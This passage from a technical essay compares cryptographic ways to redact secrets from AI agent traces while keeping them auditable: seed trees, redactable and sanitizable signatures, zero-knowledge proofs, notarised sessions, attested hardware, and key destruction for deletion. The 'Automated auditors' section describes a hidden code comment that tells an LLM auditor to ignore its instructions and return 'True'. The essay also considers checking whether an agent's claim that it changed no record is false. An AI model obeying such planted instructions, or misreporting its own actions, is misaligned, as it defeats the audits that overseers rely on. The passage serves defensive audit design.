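The holder needs to store only the text, the signature and s, because it can recompute everything else. To hide line 4, the holder sends the verifier the other seven lines, the digest of line 4, and three seeds: s1, s00 and the seed for line 3. The verifier derives the salts for lines 5 to 8 from s1, and those for lines 1 and 2 from s00. It can't compute s01 or s from these seeds, so the salt for line 4 stays secret. The verifier then recomputes the root and checks the signature as usual.

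With 16-byte seeds and 32-byte digests, the holder sends 80 bytes in addition to the text and signature. Seven separate salts and the digest would take 144 bytes. To hide one line in a million-line trace, the holder sends 20 seeds and a digest, or 352 bytes, instead of about 16 megabytes of salts. Adjacent hidden lines can share a digest. If the holder also hides line 3, it sends the digest that covers lines 3 and 4 together, along with s1 and s00.

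The tree also lets the holder destroy a single salt, which a master key for all the salts does not allow. The holder can delete s, s0, s01 and the seed for line 4, and keep the three seeds that cover the other lines. If no other copy of the deleted seeds exists, nobody can then test guesses at the password, but the other seven lines remain verifiable.

Another of Johnson and colleagues' schemes has a signature of fixed size. Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, in *Sanitizable Signatures* (2005), explain that the signer publishes a number v and a modulus n whose prime factors only the signer knows. For a message in three parts, the signer hashes each part with its position and a document identifier to get h₁, h₂ and h₃, and computes:

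y = v^(1/(h₁h₂h₃)) mod n

The verifier raises y to the power h₁h₂h₃ and checks that the result is v. To remove the second part, anyone can raise y to the power h₂. The result is v^(1/(h₁h₃)), a valid signature on the first and third parts that no longer depends on the removed text. The remaining parts keep their position numbers, so the reader can still see that the second is missing.

### Hiding how much is missing

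The length of a gap can reveal the redacted text. *Short Redactable Signatures for Strings using Random Trees* (Chang, Lim and Xu, 2009) gives the example of "Approved" and "Not Approved". A reader who knows that the redacted text was one of these can tell which from the length of the gap.

Chang and colleagues hide the document's original length by giving the seed tree a random shape. In their example, Bob chooses a tree with either 6 or 100 leaves, removes a consecutive run of leaves so that 5 remain, and shows Alice the result. She can't guess the original number of leaves better than chance. A reader can still see where each gap is. The signature's size is proportional to t log n, where t is the number of gaps and n is the length of the document, so it grows only slowly with document length.

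*Efficient Transparent Redactable Signatures with a Single Signature Invocation* (Haber, Horne and Zhang, 2016) presents two schemes that also hide the location and number of the gaps. They shuffle the commitments and mix in dummy values, similar to the decoy digests in SD-JWT. Shuffling destroys the order of the text, so the signer has to encode the order of the parts separately. The first scheme does this for every pair of parts, so its size grows with the square of the number of parts. The second has an expected size proportional to the number of parts. Both need only hashing, random number generation and one ordinary signature.

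### The general framework

Each early redactable signature scheme suited one kind of data, such as a set, a list or a tree, and had its own security definitions. Derler and colleagues replaced these with one model in which the signer attaches a description of the permitted removals, called ADM, to each message. The redactor's instructions, called MOD, must comply with ADM. ADM's contents depend on the data and can include parts that cannot be removed and dependencies between parts.

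Derler and colleagues' scheme for sets uses a cryptographic accumulator, which condenses a set into one short value. Each member has a witness, a value that proves its membership. A Merkle root with its inclusion proofs works similarly, but the scheme requires an accumulator that reveals nothing about members the reader can't see. The recorder accumulates all the parts, signs the accumulator value together with the list of fixed parts, and adds a witness for each part. The holder removes a part by deleting it and its witness. The verifier checks the signature and each remaining witness, and rejects the record if any fixed part is missing.

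Lists are harder because the verifier must be able to check the order, but numbering the parts would show where some had been removed. Suppose R2 has three lines: "205 passed", "9 failed" and "finished". The recorder draws random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃ and attaches an accumulator to each line. The first line's accumulator contains r₁, the second's contains r₁ and r₂, and the third's contains all three. If the holder removes "9 failed" and its random number, the verifier can still confirm that "205 passed" came before "finished", because r₁ is in the accumulator for "finished", but can't tell that r₂ is in there too. The holder can't swap the two remaining lines, because that would require a witness that r₃ is in the first line's accumulator, and none exists.

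In its simplest form, this requires each line to have one witness for itself and one for every line before it, or 500,500 witnesses for 1,000 lines. Some accumulators prove several memberships with one witness, which reduces the number to one per line. A third scheme replaces these accumulators with commitments to the line numbers and zero-knowledge proofs that the numbers are in order. Making new proofs after a removal requires the random values used to create the commitments, so only people who receive those values from the recorder can redact.

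*A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (2022) divides the power to redact among n parties, at least t of whom have to cooperate. A customer could insist on this so that the company couldn't remove anything without an independent custodian's agreement. The scheme's security definitions cover only a single redaction of each document, so it may not suit traces that a company redacts again for each new reader.

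### Parts that nobody may remove

Fixed parts are probably the most useful feature of this framework for agent traces. When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, normally 0 for success. A test program with nine failures would typically return 1. If the recorder marks the exit code of R2 as fixed, the holder can still hide the line "9 failed", but the verifier will see the exit code of 1. The recorder could also fix the sequence number, the time and the name of the program that ran.

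A Merkle tree can have fixed parts without an accumulator. The recorder signs the root, the number of leaves, and a list of the leaves that the holder must show. The verifier's software rejects any copy that is missing a leaf on the list. The holder can't shorten the list because the signature covers it.

The recorder has to choose the fixed parts before anyone knows what they will contain. Some commands include a password as an argument. If the recorder fixed the whole command line, the holder would have to reveal the password or withhold the entire record. It's safer to fix only fields with a narrow format, such as exit codes.

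Bull, Newmarch and Zheng (2002) extended content extraction signatures to let the signer specify which fragments must accompany a given fragment and which may. A recorder could use this to require that any line of test output appear with the command that produced it.

Derler and colleagues' model also covers schemes that let a redactor forbid further removals. In the previous section's example, a consultant dropped "9 failed" from a test result before forwarding it to the customer. With such a scheme, the company could have locked that line before giving the record to the consultant.

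### Replacing text with a sanitizable signature

A redactable signature lets people remove text but not replace it. If the holder replaced the phone number in R3 with a pseudonym such as [PHONE_1], the signature would fail. Ateniese and colleagues' sanitizable signatures allow this. The signer chooses which blocks of the document may change and names one party, the censor, who may change them. The signature stays valid if the censor changes those blocks, but fails if the censor changes any other block or if someone else changes anything.

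This works because of a chameleon hash, a hash function with a private key. Anyone can compute the hash of a message m with a random value r. Only someone with the private key can feasibly find a different message and random value that give the same hash, and they can do so easily for any message.

A simple version, due to Krawczyk and Rabin, works with powers of a number g. The censor's private key is x, the public key is y = gˣ, and the hash is:

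CH(m, r) = gᵐ · yʳ mod p

As a toy example, let p = 23, g = 2 and x = 3, so y = 8. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic in the exponents is modulo 11. The message 5 with the random value 4 hashes to 2⁵ · 8⁴ mod 23 = 18. To replace the message with 9, the censor needs a new random value r′ such that:

5 + 3·4 = 9 + 3·r′ (mod 11)

The solution is r′ = 10, and 2⁹ · 8¹⁰ mod 23 is also 18. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out x from y.

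With this simple chameleon hash, anyone who sees both versions can calculate the private key. In the example, x = (9 − 5) ÷ (4 − 10) mod 11 = 3. Ateniese and colleagues therefore use a more complicated one that does not reveal the key.

To sign a record, the recorder gives it a random identifier and divides it into blocks. It replaces each changeable block with a chameleon hash of the identifier, the block's position and its text, under the censor's public key. It leaves the other blocks unchanged. It then signs the identifier, the resulting blocks, the number of blocks and the censor's public key. Including the identifier and position in each hash prevents anyone from moving an edited block to another place or record.

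If R3 is such a record and the company is the censor, the company can replace the phone number with [PHONE_1] and compute a new random value for that block. The chameleon hash doesn't change, so the signature doesn't either. The company can also restore the real number later. With a redactable signature, a reader who has only the redacted copy can't restore what was removed.

### Proving who changed what

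Suppose the recorder had made the test summary in R2 changeable, and the company replaced "9 failed" with "0 failed". The signature would still be valid, and the verifier could not detect the change. The recorder could prove the change to a judge by producing the original text and random value. Two different texts with the same chameleon hash show that the censor was involved, because only the censor could have found the second one.

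This proof depends on the recorder keeping the original. It also doesn't show which version came first, since an edited block looks like an original one. A company accused of changing 9 to 0 could claim that it had changed 0 to 9. An anchored, salted digest of the original would show which came first. If the company controls both the recorder's key and the censor's key, the judge can't tell from the two versions who made the change.

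*Unlinkability of Sanitizable Signatures* (Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, 2010) lists five properties that Ateniese and colleagues discussed: unforgeability, immutability of the non-sanitizable blocks, privacy, transparency and accountability. Researchers later formally defined these properties and proved that a modified version of the original scheme satisfies them.

The signer can limit replacements by putting an unchangeable label, such as "integer from 0 to 100", before the block. The verifier then checks that the block fits the label. This would stop a company from hiding an error message in a field for phone numbers, but it would not stop the company from changing a 9 to a 0 in an integer field. A recorder should therefore never make test results changeable, whatever the label.

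Chameleon hashes also allow redactable blockchains. An ordinary blockchain is a hash chain of blocks. If the links use a chameleon hash, whoever has the private key can rewrite a block and choose a new random value so that the later links still match. Designers can split the key among several parties so that none can rewrite the chain alone. This could help remove personal data from a log that many parties share, but it defeats the purpose of an anchor. Someone could rewrite a record added between March and June, and the chain would still connect the March head to the June head.

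### Why evidence needs visible gaps

Derler and colleagues consider transparency important because a reader who can see where text was removed may be able to infer something about it. They argue that schemes without transparency contradict the purpose of redactable signatures, which is to protect privacy. One of their examples is a hospital that passes medical records to its accounts department. An accountant has no reason to suspect the hospital of hiding a diagnosis, and a visible gap could reveal that the patient has a sensitive condition.

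The holder of an agent trace, by contrast, may have an interest in the result of the audit. With a transparent signature, the holder could remove a database command that contradicted R4, and the trace would still look complete to the auditor. A signed count of the records would expose the removal but would also defeat the transparency.

Ateniese and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish two forms of transparency. Under strong transparency, the reader doesn't know which blocks the censor could have changed. Under weak transparency, the reader knows which blocks those are, but not whether the censor changed them. They note that the public would probably prefer the weak form for government documents released under freedom of information law, and their own scheme provides only that form. Even weak transparency is a poor fit for traces, because an auditor needs to know whether the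 phone number in R3 is real before comparing it with the number in a later command.

For most traces, I think the recorder should choose a scheme that is unforgeable and private, shows every gap, and has fixed parts. Where the length of a gap could reveal the answer, as with "Not Approved", Chang and colleagues' method would hide the length but still show the gap. Context hiding would be a disadvantage because it prevents the linking that auditors often need. Derler and colleagues do not require it, because most real documents contain identifiers that link them anyway.

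| Scheme | What a reader can tell about missing or changed text | Size of the signature data |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with a tree of seeds | Where it was and how many parts | One signature, plus up to about log₂ n seeds and a digest for each gap |
| Chang and colleagues | Where it was | Grows with t log n for t gaps |
| Haber and colleagues, second scheme | Very little | Expected to grow with n |
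| Derler and colleagues, lists | Nothing | Grows with n² or n, depending on the accumulator |
| Ateniese and colleagues | Which blocks the censor could have changed | Grows with the number of changeable blocks |

### Measured costs

In 2005, Ateniese and colleagues timed their scheme on a Pentium 4 computer, using a document of two one-kilobyte blocks, one of which could be changed. *Redactable Signature Schemes and Zero-knowledge Proofs* (Kumara, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) tests a redactable signature on a digital identity document by removing everything except the name and country.

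| Scheme | Signing | Removing or replacing text | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RSA signature, 2005 | 10.7 ms | Not possible | 0.6 ms |
| Ateniese and colleagues, 2005 | 44.5 ms | 28.2 ms | 34.5 ms |
| Kumara and colleagues, 2023 | 545 ms | 825 ms | 311 ms |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because the computers, documents and key types differ. Kumara and colleagues' code is a proof of concept, so a polished version might be much faster. The 2005 test used 1,024-bit keys, which are too short for new systems. Longer keys would slow the scheme down, though modern processors would offset at least part of that.

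These times add up because a trace can have thousands of removable parts. On the 2005 computer, one chameleon hash took 33.9 milliseconds and one SHA-1 hash took 0.027 milliseconds. A trace with 1,000 changeable lines would therefore need about 34 seconds of chameleon hashing. A Merkle tree over the same lines needs 1,999 ordinary hashes, which would take about 0.05 seconds, plus one signature.

Schemes that sign many relations between parts can be far slower. *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data* (2010), whose security model Derler and colleagues generalised, describes a scheme that can need about n² signatures when a node has many children. A record with 1,000 lines could therefore need about a million signatures, which would take three hours at the 2005 speed for RSA.

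Kumara and colleagues' redactable signature consists of four group elements and takes 1,344 bytes, however many fields the holder removes. A Merkle proof for one record out of a million takes 640 bytes, so the redactable signature is smaller once the holder reveals three or more widely separated records. But the scheme's public key grows with the number of fields. For a million fields, the key would contain about three million group elements and probably take up more than 100 megabytes.

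### Use in practice

*Overview of Functional and Malleable Signature Schemes* (Demirel, Derler and colleagues, 2015), a survey for a European Union research project, described signatures of this kind as very promising but not yet well known. That still seems true for agent traces. The agent logs in the previous two sections all rely on ordinary signatures and hashes, as do two other systems from 2026.

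NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages an agent's run as a file that an outsider can check. It seals each run with an ordinary signature, a timestamp, an entry in a Merkle log and a signed statement that the software removed secrets. In a test with 14 types of planted credential, the redaction rules removed all 14 and left nine harmless decoys alone. But whoever controls the signing key can still sign a false record without detection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic proof of a redaction. The tools mask secrets on screen or remove them before export.

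The other system, *aiAuthZ* (2026), approves or refuses agents' actions and keeps a hash chain of its decisions. The chain covers digests of the content, not the encrypted content, so the operator can delete old content without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* also adds an entry to the chain for each redaction, so a verifier can see that it took place. This design does not support selective disclosure within a record, but it needs only standard hash functions and leaves a visible gap, which an auditor wants.

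## Proving statements about text that stays hidden

The signatures described so far let an auditor see that the company removed part of R1 and confirm that the rest is genuine. But even with a redaction receipt, the auditor has to trust the company's claim that the missing part was a password and not an error message. To offer better evidence, the company can prove a statement about the hidden text, involve an outside witness when the text arrives, or let protected hardware or a neutral person read the text for the auditor.

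### Zero-knowledge proofs of redaction

Suppose R1 also contained an access key for Amazon's cloud, and the recorder replaced it with a salted commitment C. Such keys match a simple pattern P, the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. The holder can keep the key v and the salt r secret and give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

There exist v and r such that C = H(r || v) and v matches P.

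*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) applies this idea to photographs. A camera signs the location of a photo, and a publisher later replaces the location with a proof that it lies within some distance of a public point. The camera's signed hash is meant to tie the proof to the original location, but the paper's formal definition introduces a new commitment without requiring it to contain the value the camera signed. A dishonest publisher could therefore satisfy the definition by committing to a false location and proving a true statement about that location. To prevent this in a trace, the proof should use the commitment that the recorder signed.

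A more general proof works on a record with an ordinary signature. The auditor knows the recorder's public key, the redacted text m\*, the positions of the removed spans and the pattern P. The holder keeps the original text m and its signature secret, and proves that:

1. The signature on m is valid under the recorder's key.
2. m\* and m are identical outside the removed spans.
3. Every removed span of m matches P.

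*zkTax* (2023), a design that lets taxpayers show redacted copies of signed tax data, is based on the first two conditions. *Towards Data Redaction in Bitcoin* (2023) uses a similar proof to show that someone deleted text only where the rules permit it. A salted Merkle tree can establish the first two conditions with far less computation, but it cannot establish the third.

With this proof, the recorder also doesn't have to divide the text before signing it. The holder can hide k7Wq2m in the middle of a database login even if the recorder signed the whole line as one piece. The signature has to stay hidden too, because anyone who had it could use it to check guesses at the hidden text.

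### Checking a pattern inside a proof

Most mail servers sign outgoing email, so an email is a ready-made signed record. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, built a system that proves a redacted email comes from a signed original. It checks a pattern as follows:

1. Software turns the pattern into numbered states with permitted steps between them. For the Amazon key, the letter A leads from state 0 to state 1, K leads from state 1 to state 2, and so on.
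2. The holder runs an ordinary pattern matcher on the hidden text and records the path it took through the states.
3. The proof establishes that the path begins in a starting state, takes only permitted steps and ends in an accepting state, and that its letters come from the signed text.

Checking a path takes less work than searching for one, so the search is done outside the proof. One version of the system encodes each step as a single number, s + 257b + 257²s′, where s and s′ are the old and new states and b is the byte. The step from state 0 to state 1 on the letter A, which is byte 65, becomes 0 + 16,705 + 66,049 = 82,754. This number is then looked up in a table of permitted steps.

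Computing SHA-256 inside the proof takes up most of the proving time. The holder can instead hash the first part of the message outside the proof and publish the intermediate result. Doing this for 75% of the message cut proving time by 39%. But anyone can test guesses about that text against the intermediate result, as they could with a plain digest, so a holder should use this shortcut only when the text hashed outside the proof contains nothing guessable.

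Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024), in *Reef*, avoid SHA-256 by using a type of commitment that lets the proof jump to any position in the text. Their system can also prove that hidden text does not match a pattern. These are the measured costs:

| System | Hidden data | Making the proof | Proof size | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and Collomosse | One location | 0.64 s | 768 bytes | 0.22 s |
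| Londhe and colleagues, Groth16 | Signed email, up to about 6 KB | 6.9–33.0 s | 805 bytes | 0.19 s |
| Londhe and colleagues, UltraHonk | Signed email, up to about 6 KB | 3.8–15.1 s | 14 KB | 1.7–5.8 s |
| Reef, small email | 415 characters | 3.5 s | 33 KB | 0.55 s |
| Reef, large email | 1,000 characters | 6.7 s | 33 KB | 0.70 s |

Groth16 and UltraHonk are general methods for building such proofs. Groth16 needs a new setup for each type of statement. Anyone who kept the secret values generated during the setup could forge proofs, so the holder should not run it alone.

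Reef's times leave out two steps. The first is proving that the committed text is the text the mail server signed. A recorder could avoid this step by making and signing Reef's commitment itself. The second is preparing each pattern, which took 37 seconds for the small email and 218 seconds for the large one. The pattern contains the visible text, with wildcards in place of the hidden text, so every redacted record would need its own preparation.

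None of these systems could handle a whole trace with a reasonable amount of computation. The Groth16 version needs about 545 equations per byte, so the 0.8-megabyte trace from the earlier example would need about 436 million, far above the limit of about 4.2 million. It would make more sense to prove statements about a few disputed lines, each with its own commitment.

### What a pattern can establish about R1 and R3

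This method suits the Amazon key because ordinary text almost never matches the key's pattern. It doesn't suit the database password in R1, because a pattern for six letters or digits matches k7Wq2m but also matches ordinary words such as "failed". If the visible text just before the gap is "DB_PASSWORD=", that label is better evidence of a password than the proof is.

The phone number in R3 has a similar problem, since a ten-digit pattern also matches order numbers and many timestamps. *Coral*, by Angel, Celi and colleagues, describes a system that first proves that the hidden bytes form a properly structured document, such as a reply from a web service, and then lets the holder prove something about a particular field. An auditor would know that the ten digits came from the field named "phone" and not from a customer's comment.

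Equality proofs may be more useful for checking the agent's claim in R4 that it changed no customer record. Suppose the recorder queried the same customer again at the end of the run and committed to both phone numbers, in C₁ and C₂. The holder could prove:

There exist v, r₁ and r₂ such that C₁ = H(r₁ || v) and C₂ = H(r₂ || v).

The auditor would learn that the phone number was the same both times without learning the number. The proof wouldn't rule out a change to another field, or a change that the agent later reversed. It also depends on an honest recorder. Londhe and colleagues likewise assume that the mail server is honest, because a proof about signed text is valid even if the text is false.

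### Notarised web sessions

If the company controls the recorder's signing key, it could have invented R3 before signing it. A notarised web session can rule this out for data from another organisation's server.

The encryption on a web connection doesn't let the client prove to anyone else what the server sent. TLS, the protocol behind "https", gives both ends the same secret keys. The client can tell that a reply came from the server, but because the server never signs the reply, the client could have used those keys to fabricate one. As TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains, a record of a session that someone ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot.

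TLSNotary is a protocol from a research group at the Ethereum Foundation that adds a witness, called a notary, to the connection. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes the default mode, which would work as follows if R3 came from an outside customer database with a web interface:

1. The agent's machine connects to the database service. The machine and the notary each hold part of the session keys and operate the connection together. They use multi-party computation, which lets them compute with their combined secrets without showing them to each other.
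2. The machine sends the query and receives the reply. The service sees an ordinary connection.
3. The notary signs commitments to the query, the reply and the server's identity.
4. The holder later reveals parts of the query and reply. The auditor checks them against the commitments, the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The notary withholds its share of the keys during the session (TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*), so the company can't forge a reply that passes TLS's checks. The auditor can therefore authenticate R3 even though the service knows nothing about the notary and signed nothing for the auditor.

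The notary can't read the query or the reply, and in this mode it doesn't learn which server the machine contacted. It can presumably see when data passed and roughly how much. The holder can hide the API key in the query and the phone number in the reply, and can add a zero-knowledge proof about either. *DECO* (2019) describes an earlier protocol with the same aim. It lets the client prove that data came from a particular server and, optionally, that a statement about the data is true.

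The auditor still has to trust the notary, because a notary working with the company could fabricate a session. An auditor who is online during the run can act as the notary. Otherwise, the company could use several independent notaries and require a minimum number to agree. Either way, the notary has to be present during the session, so a company can't notarise old traces when a dispute begins.

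*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes notarised sessions for agent traces, in which the server can be any web service the agent calls. These services include the model's provider, so a notary could help show that R4 is the message the model returned. This is harder when an intermediary forwards the agent's requests. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing notary methods would let the intermediary read the text, prevent it from assembling some queries, or require proofs over the full request and reply that take a lot of computation.

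### The cost of a notary

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply:

| Connection | Default mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 5G mobile | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

In the default mode, the machine uploads about 30 megabytes before each session. If an agent made 200 separate web calls over cable, notarising them all would take about 48 minutes and require about 6 gigabytes of uploads. TLSNotary released a first beta in November 2026, so current times may be shorter.

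In proxy mode, the notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The agent's machine holds the full session keys and afterwards proves in zero knowledge that the copied traffic fits a genuine session with those keys. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the network between the notary and the server could substitute a fake server. The notary also learns which server the agent used, and some servers block connections from data centres, where a notary is likely to run.

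Notarisation can't help with R1, because the agent read that file from its own disk and no server was involved. It adds little to R3 if the company owns the customer database, since the company could put false data on its own server. TLSNotary also supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't be used with servers that accept only the newer TLS 1.3. PSE's *TLSNotary* roadmap listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

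### Redactors in attested hardware

Some companies are choosing speed over cryptographic proof. The payment service Peer recently moved its checks from a TLSNotary-style protocol to protected hardware, which cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one second (TLSNotary, *Where does your trust live?*, 2026). The checks now depend on trusting the chip and its manufacturer. TLSNotary acknowledges that it is not neutral about the change.

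This hardware is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as an isolated region whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the operating system can't read it. The processor also computes a digest of the loaded code, called a measurement, and signs it in an attestation report. Anyone can check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

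A company could run its redactor this way:

1. It loads the redactor and the encrypted trace into the TEE.
2. The redactor checks the recorder's signature and the number of records, then removes the secrets.
3. The processor signs a report containing the redactor's measurement, the trace's signed root, the redaction rules and a digest of the redacted copy.
4. The auditor checks the report and compares the measurement with that of a redactor the auditor trusts.

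The report ties the redacted copy to that program, those rules and that trace. The report has to include the rules because the company could otherwise add one that removes "9 failed". The method works for both R1 and R3, and it can cover whole traces because the redactor is ordinary software. The redactor can also use a language model to find names that no pattern would match. But attestation doesn't improve detection, so a redactor that misses one password in a hundred will miss just as many inside a TEE.

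The auditor also needs to know what the measured code does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) has users inspect the published source code, rebuild it and confirm that the result has the same measurement. This doesn't work if the redactor's code is secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) instead proposes using one TEE to build the program and another to run automated audits on its source. Both attestations include the source code's digest, so a reader can connect the audit results to the running program without seeing the code.

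TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attacks. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that someone with access to the machine can carry out an attack called TEE.fail in 15 minutes for $1,000. A company under suspicion should therefore not run the TEE in its own building.

### Automated auditors

A program in a TEE could also read the raw trace and answer questions about it, such as whether any database command changed a customer's record. For R3, that answer would be more useful to an auditor than proof that a gap contains ten digits.

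*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a language-model auditor that inspects private code and answers yes-or-no questions about it, with a signed transcript. In one audit, it found no build outputs or execution logs to support a summary's claim that the software worked. The auditor currently calls outside model services, so a company that used it on R1 would send them the password. Its developers expect model providers to offer models that run in protected hardware.

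Hidden instructions are a greater risk. A comment in the code might tell the auditor to ignore its instructions and return "True". The signed transcript would contain the comment, but the verifier isn't allowed to read it. Traces are especially vulnerable because the agent under audit wrote part of the text.

A company could also run an audit repeatedly and show only the best result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design for testing AI models in TEEs. The auditor and regulator agree on the test in advance, and the result goes into a public log. If the log had to include every run, the company couldn't hide the bad results.

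### Challenging a redaction

Letting the auditor question particular redactions often takes less work. A patent by Golle, Chow and Staddon, *Method and apparatus for verifying integrity of redacted documents*, describes one procedure. For each removed string M, the owner gives the recipient, here the auditor, a commitment C(M, R), where R is the salt. A recipient who suspects that the missing text is "9 failed" submits that string as T, gets back a value R′, and compares C(T, R′) with the original commitment. A match shows that the guess was right.

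A mismatch is convincing only if the owner can't return a wrong R′ to conceal a correct guess. The owner must also limit the number of challenges, or the recipient could try phone numbers for R3 until one matched. With ten challenges, the chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in a billion. The method is therefore good for testing a specific suspicion, but it can't confirm that the gap in R1 is a password unless the auditor already knows the password.

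A neutral third party can confirm whether the removed text is a password without advanced cryptography. The company gives that person the text and its salt. The person recomputes the signed commitment to check that the text is genuine, then tells the auditor whether it is a password. This would work today for R1 and R3, although the third party would see the secrets.

When there are too many redactions to check them all, an auditor can check a random sample. If 5% of redactions are improper, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. The auditor should pick the sample after the recorder has signed the commitments. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single important deletion. If the company hid one failed test among 1,000 redactions, 59 checks would find it only 5.9% of the time. The auditor should therefore also challenge every gap in the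 test results and database commands.

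## Retention tiers, expiry and deletion by destroying keys

An auditor can challenge a gap in a trace, or sample the trace's redactions, only while the holder still has the original text and its salts. But a company that keeps every original builds up a store of live passwords and phone numbers, like the one Cursor's attacker found. The company can limit this risk by letting different parts of a trace expire at different times.

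### Three tiers

The periods in this scheme are examples, and a company would choose its own.

| Tier | What it holds | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The signed original, encrypted, with all its salts | 30 days |
| Redacted | The trace without secrets and personal data, with the salts for the visible parts | 12 months |
| Proofs | Digests, signatures, redaction receipts and anchors | 7 years |

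Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day, and each trace has 200 records and 0.8 megabytes of text. Once the scheme has been running for seven years, the tiers hold:

- Raw: 1,000 × 0.8 MB × 30 = 24 GB
- Redacted: 1,000 × 0.8 MB × 365 = 292 GB
- Proofs, at one 32-byte digest per record: 1,000 × 200 × 32 bytes × 365 × 7 ≈ 16 GB

All of this is cheap to store, so the main reason to delete raw traces is the damage a thief could do with them. With two secrets in each trace, the raw tier holds 60,000 secrets at any time. If the company kept raw traces for a year, the tier would hold 730,000.

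Before a raw trace expires, the company should run its detector again, because newer rules may find secrets that the first pass missed. It should also check the redacted copy against the signed root. It can then delete the raw text and the salts for the removed parts. It must keep the salts for the visible parts, or a verifier could no longer check those parts. Deleting salts won't work if the company still has a master key for all of them, but it does work with the tree of seeds described earlier.

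Thirty days may be too short a retention period for investigating a break-in. In the Dragos study of planted credentials, the earliest of the three provider breaches dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos contacted them (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026). A company that learns in November of a break-in in July has already deleted the raw traces from July. If it had kept a list of which credentials appeared in which traces, by name and without their values, it could still tell customers which keys to replace, as Cursor did. The company also needs a way to suspend expiry for traces involved in a dispute.

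These periods apply only to the company's own copies, and the model provider may keep others. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers, and a customer can limit a request to endpoints with Zero Data Retention (ZDR) by setting `provider.zdr` to true, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). The article's English version, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), explains that a provider under ZDR does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. A customer can also change `provider.data_collection` from its default, "allow", to "deny", which excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings does less, because it excludes only providers that train on prompts.

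### Clearing payloads in aiAuthZ

Deleting a record rarely removes every copy. A database can leave deleted rows in unused parts of its file, and existing backups keep their copies. Crypto-erasure means encrypting a record and later destroying the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted text (the ciphertext) unreadable, including copies nobody has found. In a signed log, the digests must also still verify after the text is gone. Three designs for agent logs handle this differently.

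*aiAuthZ* calls its retention method "crypto-erasure", but the method doesn't destroy any keys. The gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results with AES-256-GCM under a single master key. When a row is older than the retention period, the software clears its encrypted payload. The chain still verifies because it covers digests of the content, not the ciphertext.

Suppose R3 went through this gateway and the software cleared its payload last month. A backup from before then still contains the encrypted phone number, which can be decrypted with the master key. The gateway still uses that key for current rows, so destroying it would make every current record unreadable along with the old backup. The operator could avoid this by using a new random key each month and destroying it when that month's records expire.

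Even then, the digest of the content would remain. The paper describes no salt for it, so an attacker could probably still guess the phone number.

### Epoch keys in Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, give every event its own key. The recorder stores an event's full content, the payload, in encrypted form outside the log. The log entry contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, a sequence number, the previous entry's digest, and some plain metadata such as the time and the tool's name. The recorder groups events into epochs and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. Its keys come from a master secret in two steps:

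- epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)
- event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and nobody can feasibly recover the original key from the derived one. The holder can therefore give an auditor the key for R3 without exposing any other event. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the log.

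This arrangement makes deletion harder. If the holder deletes R3's key, anyone with the epoch key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the holder to destroy or re-wrap the epoch key. But anyone with the master secret and the epoch number can recompute the epoch key, so the holder would have to destroy the master secret too, which would affect every epoch. A better design would generate each epoch key at random.

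If R3 shared a random epoch key with 99 other events, the holder could erase it as follows:

1. Decrypt the other 99 payloads.
2. Encrypt them again under a new key.
3. Destroy every copy of the old key.

The old ciphertexts then become unreadable, including any backup copies of R3. The log doesn't change, because its hashes cover the unencrypted payloads. A tree of seeds would avoid the re-encryption. The holder would delete the seeds on the path to R3's key and keep at most seven others, enough to compute the remaining 99 keys.

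As with *aiAuthZ*, the payload hash survives erasure. An attacker who has the rest of R3 could use the hash to test guesses at the phone number.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well the log detects tampering. They altered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two. They also tested forks, in which a company shows different histories to different verifiers.

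| Configuration | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| With hash chain | 90% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle tree as well | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring as well | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

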